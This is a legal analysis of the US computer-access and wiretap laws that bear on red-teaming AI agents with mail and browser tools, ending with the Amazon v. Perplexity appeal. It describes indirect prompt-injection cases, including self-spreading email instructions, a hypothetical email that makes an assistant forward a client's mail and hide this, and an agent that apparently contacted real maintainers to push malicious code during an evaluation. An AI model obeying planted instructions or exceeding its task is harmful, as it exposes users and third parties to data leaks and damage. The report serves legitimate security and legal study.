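# Legal risk in red-teaming AI agents connected to third-party systems

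## Why testing an agent reaches other people's systems

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. AI companies and outside researchers red-team the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, looking for ways to make a model leak secrets or ignore its rules. This testing increasingly involves agents, which are AI models that can take actions, such as booking a flight, through tools like a browser, an email account or a command line. Many agents also have a memory and a workspace that persist between steps, according to *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of attacks on long tasks. Something an agent reads early on can therefore shape a message it sends much later.

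Legal risk arises because the agent's tools connect the model to computers that belong to other people, and a security test of the agent reaches those computers too. The tester (the person or organization that runs the red-teaming) may work for the developer (the company that makes the model or agent) or have its permission. Neither gives much legal protection when the developer does not own the shop the agent logs in to or the server it sends mail through. This report deals with United States law. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), penalizes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Authorization is permission to use a computer or a part of it, and only someone with power over that computer can give it.

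### Indirect prompt injection

Much of the testing concerns indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent acts on them as though they came from its user. This can happen because a language model takes in the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page it opens as a single run of text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no authority to direct it. The person who plants the instructions does not have to break into anything, because the attack uses permissions the agent already has, such as permission to read a mailbox and send email from it.

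In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and demonstrated the idea that text in a web page or an email could take over someone else's chatbot session. Until then, prompt injection had mostly meant people typing at a chatbot to get around its restrictions in their own session. Greshake and colleagues built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling mail, looking up contacts and keeping notes. One incoming email made the application send the same planted instruction on to people in the address book. In another test, the application saved the instruction in its notes, and the instruction took effect again in a later session. They also made Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, coax a user into giving a name and then put the name in a link. Against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool,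 the method worked much less well in larger programs. The paper showed that such attacks were possible and easy to write, but it reported no success rates.

Prompt injection has been hard to fix because of how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. David C called the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with real powers that an outsider may always be able to trick into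 misusing them, and doubted that the problem would ever be fully fixed.

OpenAI took much the same view that month. Its post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's automated attacker had found an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. In June 2026, Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organization, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

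The success rate of indirect prompt injection has changed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to provoke. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for one-shot attacks of this kind.

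Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports even lower figures. On a benchmark that grew out of such contests, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one try and 1.0 percent with fifteen. With fifteen tries, an attacker succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other developer, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the rest.

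The 1.0 percent depends on the test as well as the model. The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against other models, and Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse against attacks tailored to them. Scores also change when the test changes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 2.0 percent within fifteen tries for an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8 percent, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and some other changes in test conditions.

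Products in daily use also still fail. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* that researchers had found a way around the guardrails of Manus, a commercial agent. In August, according to the software developer Simon Willison, the researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's programming agent to run hostile code in what he said was 80 percent of tries. In that attack, the agent unpacked an archive and ran a program without noticing a malicious file inside, rather than following a planted instruction. People who depend on agents therefore have good reason to want the testing to continue.

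### One company's computers, or many

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) assesses the legal exposure of people who attack machine-learning systems. It assumes a simple arrangement in which a customer pays for an image-recognition service, sends it a query and gets back a label. The customer is a legitimate user, bound by terms of service modeled on Google's. The paper finds plenty of legal uncertainty even there, but all of it concerns two parties who already have a contract.

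Probing a chatbot today has nearly the same shape. A chatbot handles one user message at a time, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, and an attacker can work only with what the user types. The text goes to one company's computers, under terms the tester accepted when opening the account. The tester may well breach those terms, and the company may object, but there is only one company to ask beforehand. (A chatbot that searches the web is already partly an agent, and the neat picture starts to blur.)

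The number of owners involved in testing an agent depends on what the agent reads and does. OpenAI's list of places where its browser agent may meet a planted instruction includes emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. Anthropic, writing about its browser extension, adds advertisements and the scripts that load with a page. The agent can then act on what it finds by filling in forms, downloading files, sending money or deleting documents from cloud storage. Each of these involves somebody's computer or data, so the company that hosts the mail, the owners of the websites, the suppliers of the tools and the people whose messages the agent opens all have an interest in the test. Any of them who is neither tester nor developer, and who has not agreed to the test, is a third party to it.

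### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose an independent tester wants to know whether a commercial assistant with mail and browser tools will follow instructions in a stranger's email. She connects it to a mailbox she has used for years, since an empty one would make a poor test. From a second account, she sends that mailbox an ordinary-looking message with instructions to forward a client's latest message to an outside address and then cancel a reservation on a hotel's website. Then she asks the assistant to summarize her new mail.

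The assistant's mail tool requests the new messages from the mail host. They pass through connector software that another company supplies and arrive at the developer's servers, where the model reads them. If the injection works, the model calls the mail tool again and the host sends the client's message to the outside address. The browser tool then opens the hotel's site, where the tester's login is still active, and submits the cancellation form. Finally, the model writes the summary she asked for.

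An agent's final answer may not mention any of the actions it took on other people's systems. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 8,600 attacks succeeded, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it. A tester who reads the answers but not the logs may therefore not know whose systems her test has touched.

| Computer or data | Whose it is | Has that party agreed to the test? |
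|---|---|---|
| The model and the servers it runs on | The developer | Yes, if it employs the tester or its rules allow such tests |
| The tester's account and the messages she wrote | The tester | Yes |
| The servers that store and send her mail | The mail host | Only to ordinary use under its terms |
| The connector between assistant and mailbox | The tool supplier | Only to ordinary use under its terms |
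| The forwarded message | The client who wrote it, and anyone it discusses | No |
| The server that receives the forwarded message | The mail host at the outside address | No, unless the tester runs it |
| The website and its reservation records | The hotel | No |

The developer can permit testing only of its own systems. If it hired the tester, the first row of the table would be beyond dispute, but the other rows would not change. A public invitation from the developer to attack its assistant would have the same effect.

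Some of the rows have no clear yes or no answer. The mail host has agreed to carry the tester's mail, but whether that covers messages designed to hijack software depends on the wording of its terms. The hotel routinely takes cancellations from customers, and the tester is canceling her own reservation, which counts in her favor. But the hotel has not agreed to be used for testing, and it may have rules against automated visitors. US courts have only begun to consider whether a customer's login is enough permission for the customer's agent. The client's position is the clearest, because he wrote a message to one person and it was sent to another during a test.

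### By design, by side effect, and by the agent's own action

The hotel's website is part of the example by design, because the tester named it in the planted instruction. Testers also reach third parties by design when they put a planted instruction on a public forum or in a shared code library, where strangers' agents may read it too. Greshake and colleagues took care to avoid this. They tested Bing Chat on web pages stored on their own machines, and they used a mock search engine for one attack that required a page in a public search index. Microsoft's live chatbot still processed the text, but no other user's session could pick up the instructions. The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft and OpenAI.

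A test conducted by email has to use the mail host's servers, even though the tester has no interest in them. Willison describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to extract a secret from it. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Irarrázaval owned the assistant and had agreed to the attempts, but the volume of incoming mail led Google to suspend the account.

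A failed injection still passes through the mail host, and better defenses lead to more failed attempts. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues took about 31 attempts for each success, and about 200 against its most resistant model, but it used simulated tools and purpose-built web pages. On live accounts, every attempt in an email scenario would have sent another message through a company's server. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that bulk email that overwhelms a receiving system has already led to claims under the CFAA. Nothing suggests that Irarrázaval's contest came close to doing that, though an automated attacker could send the same number of messages in an afternoon.

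An agent can also contact people when neither the user's request nor the planted instruction tells it to. If the hotel's form fails to load, the assistant might look up the manager's address and write to her. A real agent went further in July 2026. Willison recounts that, while working on a hacking exercise for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it emailed real software maintainers and tried to persuade them to accept malicious code. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the agents in this and several similar incidents had been told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI ran its next test of such behavior entirely in simulation.

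These differences affect a tester's legal position because intent matters under the CFAA. A tester who writes a hotel's web address into a planted instruction clearly intends the agent to go there. One who sends a few emails through a commercial host intends to use the host's servers, and will argue that she used them as any customer does. A tester whose agent reaches other systems on its own has the strongest claim that she didn't intend it, but that claim weakens with each such incident that becomes public, at least for anyone who leaves an agent connected to the open internet.

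## What US computer-access and communications laws prohibit

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to protect a small class of government and financial computers. The present version, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce. The Ninth Circuit noted in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that this covers practically any computer on the internet. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and several of the leading cases come from there. The statute therefore protects the computers of the mail host, the hotel and the tool supplier in the email example. Congress last amended the section in October 2020, according to the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, so judges have to apply a text to agents that it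 predates.

The same section defines crimes and lets victims sue. Judges must read its words the same way in criminal and civil cases, and because it is mainly a criminal statute, they resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favor.

### Access without authorization: 1030(a)(2)(C)

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) is the provision most likely to matter in an agent test. It prohibits obtaining information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A violation does not require harm to the computer or intent to steal or defraud.

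The Supreme Court treats "access" as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. The assistant in the email example does this when it opens the tester's hotel reservation. It also obtains information, because an agent can't operate a web page without taking in what is on it, and a Senate committee explained in 1986 that reading data counts as obtaining it. The tester's planted instruction makes her intent clear, so only authorization is open to dispute.

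A first offense carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the offense furthered another crime or a tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Security firms charge for red-teaming and independent testers often hope for a bounty, so a prosecutor could argue that the higher maximum applies. The statute also punishes attempts, so a tester may be liable even if the agent resists the injection.

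### When is a visitor authorized?

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a Georgia police sergeant did not exceed his authorized access when he took money to look up a license plate in a police database he was allowed to search for work. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him. Looking at permitted records for a bad reason does not exceed authorized access. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which someone either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it.

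On this reading, a tester who is allowed to view her own hotel booking is still allowed to view it as part of an experiment. But if her agent goes on to open another guest's booking, that access is unauthorized, however good the research is. She could still argue that she never intended the agent to open it.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be a technical limit or can also be a limit in a contract or policy. Much of the law on agents depends on the answer, since many websites allow anyone to register but forbid automated visitors in their terms. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points to the next footnote, where the Court linked its test to the statute's ban on trafficking in passwords. That link suggests a gate may require some form of authentication, though a lower court could reasonably decline to follow the suggestion.

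Public web pages are the easiest case. hiQ Labs, a data company, used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit divided computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. It put public profiles in the first group. LinkedIn was blocking about 95 million automated attempts a day, but the court compared such selective blocking to banning one visitor from a shopping mall, which stays open to everyone else.

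An agent that reads a hotel's public price list is fairly safe from CFAA liability under *hiQ*. But the same server may hold areas that require a login, and entering those without permission would violate the statute. The ruling was also preliminary. The court found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", which was enough to keep a temporary order in place. The judges noted that website owners might still sue for breach of contract or for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, and the companies settled, according to Wikipedia's *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*.

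### When the user agrees and the platform does not

Agents usually work inside a user's account with the user's permission, but perhaps not the platform's. The closest older precedent is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), which lawyers call *Power Ventures* after the company involved. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. Users who clicked "Yes, I do!" let Power post the offer through their Facebook accounts, and Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 emails.

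Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter on December 1 and then blocked Power's internet address. Power switched addresses and kept accessing Facebook. The court held that Power had done nothing unauthorized before the letter, because it could reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission, but that it violated the CFAA by continuing afterward. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The borrower needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building.

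The tester in the email example is in the same position as Power before it received the letter. She has a valid login, and the hotel hasn't told her to stay away. If the hotel tells her in writing to stop, continuing becomes legally dangerous, even if she routes the agent through another address or another person's account. The court said that neither "technological gamesmanship" nor enlisting a third party excuses access after permission is revoked.

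The legal effect of a hotel banning bots in its terms of service is less clear. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself for liability under the CFAA. Nor is getting around an IP address block, since a blocked user may not know about the block or may assume a roommate caused it. But the judges expressly left open whether the result would change if a website's standard terms automatically revoked permission when someone broke them, and a company that wants to keep agents out has reason to write its terms that way. In 2026, *Amazon v. Perplexity* brought to the appeals courts the question of whether an agent using a customer's login also needs the website's consent.

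The court also held Power's founder, Steven Vachani, personally liable, because the promotion was his idea and he directed it. A person who designs and runs a red-teaming exercise could likewise be sued personally, along with her employer.

### Damage: 1030(a)(5)

Three further offenses concern damage, which the statute defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. The offenses differ mainly in what the person must have intended.

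| Provision | What the person does | State of mind about the damage | What must result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command | Intends it | Damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | Recklessly causes it | Damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | None required | Damage and loss |

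The transmission offense in (a)(5)(A) has no access requirement. A tester can commit it against a computer she was entitled to contact if she meant to cause damage and had no permission to cause it. Suppose her planted instruction tells the assistant to delete a client's shared folder. An email containing that instruction is plausibly a transmission of "information" or even a "command", and the deletion impairs the client's data. If she wrote the instruction expecting the agent to carry it out, she will struggle to deny that she intended the deletion.

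The other two offenses can apply to tests that go wrong. An agent might access a supplier's system without authorization and, while looking for a file, overwrite several others. If the tester intended the access and knew the agent tended to overwrite files, a court could find her reckless. Even if she had no warning, (a)(5)(C) could apply as long as she intended the access and the supplier suffered both damage and loss.

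Ordinary messages can cause damage if enough of them arrive. After the builder Pulte Homes dismissed a union member, the Laborers' International Union urged its supporters to send the company thousands of calls and emails, and allegedly hired an auto-dialing service (Balasubramani, *Sixth Circuit*, 2011). Pulte sued, alleging that the messages kept customers from reaching its voicemail and staff from using their email. The trial court dismissed the claim because it saw no intentional damage. The Sixth Circuit revived it in *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), reasoning that a transmission causes damage if it diminishes the owner's ability to use a system or its data, even if it destroys nothing.

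The court rejected Pulte's separate claim of unauthorized access because the company had opened its phone lines and inboxes to the public. But permission to send a message doesn't include permission to send so many that the inbox stops working. A few dozen test emails are far less than what Pulte described, and even for an automated flood, (a)(5)(A) would require proof that the tester meant to impair the system. The court ruled before any trial, so it was deciding whether Pulte's allegations would amount to a violation if true.

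### Morris and the irrelevance of good motives

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the leading case on a program that spread further than its author meant. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet, to show how weak network security was. The program was supposed to be harmless and hard to notice, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers falsely report a copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway one in every seven times a computer reported having one. He badly underestimated how often computers would be checked. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers slowed or crashed, and dealing with the program cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

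Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that "intentionally" in the statute as it then stood applied only to the access. Morris also argued that he had accounts on some of the computers and had at most exceeded his authorization. The court answered that he had exploited flaws in a mail program and a directory program in ways unrelated to their intended function, and that his program had guessed passwords on other machines. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

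Congress has since rewritten the damage provisions into the three offenses in the table. The two that begin with unauthorized access still reflect the reasoning in *Morris*, while (a)(5)(A) now requires intent to damage. An agent test can closely resemble the facts of *Morris* if it uses a planted instruction that spreads itself by email, like the one Greshake and colleagues tried on their own application. With live accounts, the number of computers affected would depend on the address books of strangers. Damage to ten or more protected computers within a year is one of the harms that raise the maximum penalty to ten years for intentional damage and five years for reckless damage.

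Morris's motive did not protect him because the statute concerns what a person meant to do, not why, and he meant to enter other people's computers. The CFAA's fraud provision requires "intent to defraud" and its extortion provision requires intent to extort, but (a)(2)(C) mentions no purpose. The statute exempts lawfully authorized work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no matching exemption for security research. In *Van Buren*, a bribe did not make permitted access a crime under the CFAA, so it is hard to see how a public-spirited aim could make forbidden access lawful.

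A tester who mistakenly but reasonably believes that the hotel agreed to the test has a defense that isn't available to a tester who only believes the hotel should have agreed. In *Power Ventures*, the court considered whether the company knew it lacked authorization, and relied on internal emails to conclude that it did. Motive can also affect whether prosecutors bring charges. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent the hotel from suing.

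### Who may sue, and the 5,000-dollar threshold

Under 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue for compensation and a court order to stop it, normally within two years. The suit must involve one of five listed harms. Most plaintiffs rely on loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. The other four harms have no minimum amount: interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal government computers.

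Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, expressly including the costs of responding to the offense and assessing the damage. A company can therefore incur a loss by investigating, even if it finds that nothing is wrong. Suppose the hotel's monitoring flags the tester's cancellation because the request came from a data center and moved through the form faster than a person could. The hotel suspects that someone has stolen guests' passwords. The following figures are invented, but a small chain could easily spend this much.

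| The hotel's response | Hours | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security engineer reads the logs and checks other guests' accounts | 18 | $110 | $1,980 |
| An outside investigator looks for a wider break-in | 8 | $325 | $2,600 |
| Reservations staff confirm recent changes with guests | 14 | $38 | $532 |
| All work | 40 | | $5,112 |

Investigators find no stolen passwords and no altered records apart from one cancellation, which the tester was entitled to make. The hotel has still spent more than 5,000 dollars. It would have to prove that the costs were reasonable and that the access was unauthorized, but its case doesn't fail just because no system was broken.

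*Power Ventures* supports the hotel because the court accepted as loss the many hours Facebook's employees spent analyzing and responding to Power's campaign, which cost more than $5,000. The tester's best answer comes from a footnote in *hiQ*, where the Ninth Circuit read *Van Buren* as limiting civil suits to "technological harms" such as corrupted files, and observed that LinkedIn had alleged none. Both passages are weaker than they look, because nobody in *Power Ventures* disputed the loss, which gave the judges little reason to examine it, and the outcome in *hiQ* did not depend on whether LinkedIn could bring a civil claim for loss. The statute explicitly mentions damage assessments, which seems to favor the hotel. The tester has at best a respectable argument, which she could make only after being sued.

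Without the outside investigator, the hotel's loss would have been 2,512 dollars. The mail host might have spent another 2,700 dollars because of the same test. The statute adds up loss to "1 or more persons", which suggests that the two could combine their losses to reach the threshold. However, it expressly allows only the federal government to count losses from a related course of conduct on several computers, so the tester would argue that the hotel's and the host's losses should be totaled separately. An agent that has small effects on ten companies will cause this kind of dispute more often than a chatbot test, where one company bears all the costs.

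A plaintiff whose claim relies on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages. For many testers, the cost of defending the suit would be a bigger worry than the damages.

### California's broader wording

California's computer-crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), is section 502 of the Penal Code. The CFAA punishes someone who "accesses" a computer, but CDAFA also covers causing that access. It applies to a person who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed any computer", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal-research site. A neighboring paragraph covers anyone who uses computer services without permission or causes someone else to use them.

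CDAFA's extra words about causing access matter when an agent stands between the tester and the computer. Under the CFAA, a tester can argue that she only sent an email and that the agent, running on the developer's servers, accessed the hotel's computers. That argument has weaknesses even in federal law. A general criminal statute treats a person who willfully causes someone else's criminal act as though she had done it herself, and the court in *Power Ventures* did not count the use of a go-between in the defendant's favor. The argument has very little force under CDAFA, because planting an instruction that sends an agent to a website is a straightforward way of causing access.

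She would still have to act knowingly. If the instruction names the hotel, she knows where the agent will go. If the agent emails a stranger unprompted, a plaintiff would have to show that she knew it would cause that kind of access, and a general awareness that agents misbehave may not be enough. California separately stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff would still have to prove knowledge.

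Courts also disagree about the meaning of "knowingly and without permission", as the law firm Nossaman notes in *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California*. Some federal trial judges have found a violation only where the defendant overcame a technical barrier. The Ninth Circuit has read the paragraph on taking or using data more broadly, saying that it "merely requires knowing access", not unauthorized entry. A person with a valid password can therefore violate CDAFA by taking data without permission, even where *Van Buren* might protect her from a federal claim.

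A plaintiff can also sue more easily under the CDAFA than under the CFAA. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), requires proof that the plaintiff owns or leases the computer or data and that the defendant knowingly committed one of the prohibited acts. The plaintiff must have suffered some damage or loss, but the statute sets no $5,000 minimum. An owner can recover what it reasonably spends to check whether an intruder altered anything, and a court may award attorney's fees. The plaintiff has three years to sue, compared with two under the CFAA. If the hotel in the example were in California, its $2,512 of internal costs could support a claim without adding any costs from the mail host.

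CDAFA also prohibits introducing a "computer contaminant", which it defines as computer instructions designed to modify, damage or transmit information without the owner's permission. The legislature had viruses and worms in mind. A plain-English sentence might count as computer instructions if a language model will act on it. This question is new, and the definition could support either answer.

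The prohibitions in the California Code (2024) apply "except as provided in subdivision (h)", which exempts acts that are reasonably necessary to an employee's work assignment. Read literally, this exemption might cover a red-teamer whose employer assigned the test, but it more naturally applies to employees using their own employer's systems. It would be surprising if a company could authorize its staff to enter a stranger's computer by assigning the task.

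### Other people's messages

The hotel's complaint would be about its computer, while the client whose email the assistant forwards would complain about a message he wrote. Two federal statutes protect messages. The Stored Communications Act, passed as part of a 1986 reform, covers messages stored on a provider's system. The Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in the same reform, covers messages in transit.

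The Stored Communications Act, at 18 U.S.C. 2701, makes it a crime to intentionally access a communications provider's facility without authorization, or to exceed an authorization, and thereby obtain, alter, or block the rightful user's access to a message in electronic storage. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit said courts should interpret this provision together with the CFAA because their wording is so similar. *Van Buren*'s "gates-up-or-down" test may therefore also apply to mailboxes, though the Supreme Court has not said so.

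The law makes exceptions for access authorized by the company that provides the message service, or by a user for messages she wrote or was sent. If the recipient consents, the sender doesn't have to. Without valid consent, a person entitled to recover gets at least $1,000.

The Wiretap Act, at 18 U.S.C. 2511, prohibits intentionally intercepting a communication, which means acquiring its contents with a device. Most federal appeals courts that have considered email require the acquisition to happen during transmission, so an agent that opens last week's mail normally falls under the Stored Communications Act, while one that copies each message as it arrives is closer to interception. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a tax-agency employee who had secretly set his supervisor's email program to forward her incoming mail to him. The court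 treated this as interception even though the copying took place on a server a moment after each message came in. A planted instruction that makes an agent create a forwarding rule would do much the same thing.

Federal law allows interception if one party to the communication consents beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. Violators face up to five years in prison, and a court may award a victim $10,000 or $100 per day of violation, whichever is greater.

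California Penal Code section 631 prohibits reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, and section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without it. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is more, and needn't prove any actual damages. The consent rule can also apply to testers outside the state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a brokerage that recorded calls with California clients, even though the brokerage made the recordings in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough.

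### Three inboxes

A tester who connects an agent to her own inbox has the best legal position. As the intended recipient of the mail, she can authorize access under the Stored Communications Act and consent under the Wiretap Act. Neither statute prohibits a recipient from forwarding a message. If the agent forwards a client's message to an outside address, the client might have a claim for breach of confidence or contract, particularly if the tester is his lawyer or doctor, but he would have difficulty establishing a federal wiretapping claim.

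California law complicates even this arrangement, because the developer's servers also read the client's message and the client never agreed to that. Federal trial judges in the state disagree about how to treat companies in the developer's position. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge treated a software supplier as an extension of the customer who used its tool, like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the supplier was capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, and *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied that test to an AI product for call centers. Under the later cases, a developer that can train its models on customers' mail looks more like an outsider. The developer could argue that the agent opened the message after delivery, when it was no longer in transit. That argument is weaker for an agent that processes mail as soon as it arrives,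 and it does not help one that joins a phone call and records it.

Whether testing an agent on a colleague's inbox is legal depends on who agreed and to what. The colleague can consent as the recipient of the mail. If the inbox is a work account on the employer's own system, the employer can probably authorize access as the provider. The Third Circuit accepted that in *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), where an insurer had searched an insurance agent's stored email. Many employers now rent their mail service from Google or Microsoft, which makes it less obvious who the provider is. It is safer to get permission from both the colleague and the company.

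The permission also has to cover the test. A colleague who lets the tester connect an assistant "to try out the summaries" has not obviously agreed to a hostile email that makes the assistant forward the colleague's mail. The tester could cite *Van Buren* to argue that she was authorized to access the mailbox, whatever her purpose. That is a decent argument about reading the mailbox, but it is much weaker if the agent follows a link from an email into a payroll folder that the tester had no right to open. It is no defense to a claim that the tester caused damage by deleting messages.

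A tester has no consent to rely on when the inbox belongs to a stranger. She might reach one by placing an instruction on a public page, where somebody's agent reads it and sends her a few emails. The stranger has authorized his agent to open his mail, and the mail host has authorized the stranger, but nobody has authorized her. She would probably argue that the agent accessed the mail. That argument is available under the Stored Communications Act, which has no "causes to be accessed" wording, but CDAFA does have that wording and largely rules the argument out. If the agent keeps sending new mail as it comes in, the Wiretap Act applies more directly, because the agent could be the "device" through which she acquires the messages. Since every message has at least two parties, a single inbox may contain mail from hundreds of people, any of whom might live in California.

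## Who accesses a website when an agent does the browsing: Amazon v. Perplexity

*Power Ventures* suggests that a website's objection overrides a customer's permission for an outside company to use her account. Amazon relied on that case when it sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent in November 2025. The trial judge agreed with Amazon, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on a different point. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's customers had. This was the first federal appeals ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm blog post. The ruling helps companies that supply agents more than it helps people who test them.

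### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which customers install on their own computers. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. AI systems there choose the next step and send back an instruction, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. When the customer is logged in to Amazon, the Assistant can work inside her password-protected account and buy things for her.

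The case came to depend on what the customer's computer did and what Perplexity's servers did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that is not a party to the case, explained to the appeals court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that only the browser, on the customer's computer, exchanges data with Amazon. The customer's password stays on her device, as does the cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issues at login to recognize her next time. Perplexity's servers receive information from her computer but never contact Amazon's.

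Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Websites usually identify visiting software by its user-agent string, a line of text the browser sends with each request. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant there. In its complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, Amazon alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, which made the agent look like a human shopper. Amazon also warned that criminals could hijack the agent. Prompt injection is therefore a risk for website owners too, because a hijacked agent arrives with a real customer's login.

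Amazon tried to block Comet and sent a cease-and-desist letter in October 2025. Perplexity replied in a blog post that an agent working for a user has the user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. Amazon sued on November 4 under the CFAA and California's CDAFA.

### The March injunction

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win the case and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted the order on March 9, 2026, though she thought the question was close.

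Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The reasoning is the same as in *Power Ventures*, which requires the platform's consent as well as the user's. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete any customer data the agent had collected there.

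The ban never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the customer was the one accessing Amazon

At oral argument, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was not built with AI in mind and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (reported on Stockopedia). In the August 4 opinion, Judge Milan Smith avoided the question of an agent's intent by asking who had entered Amazon's computers.

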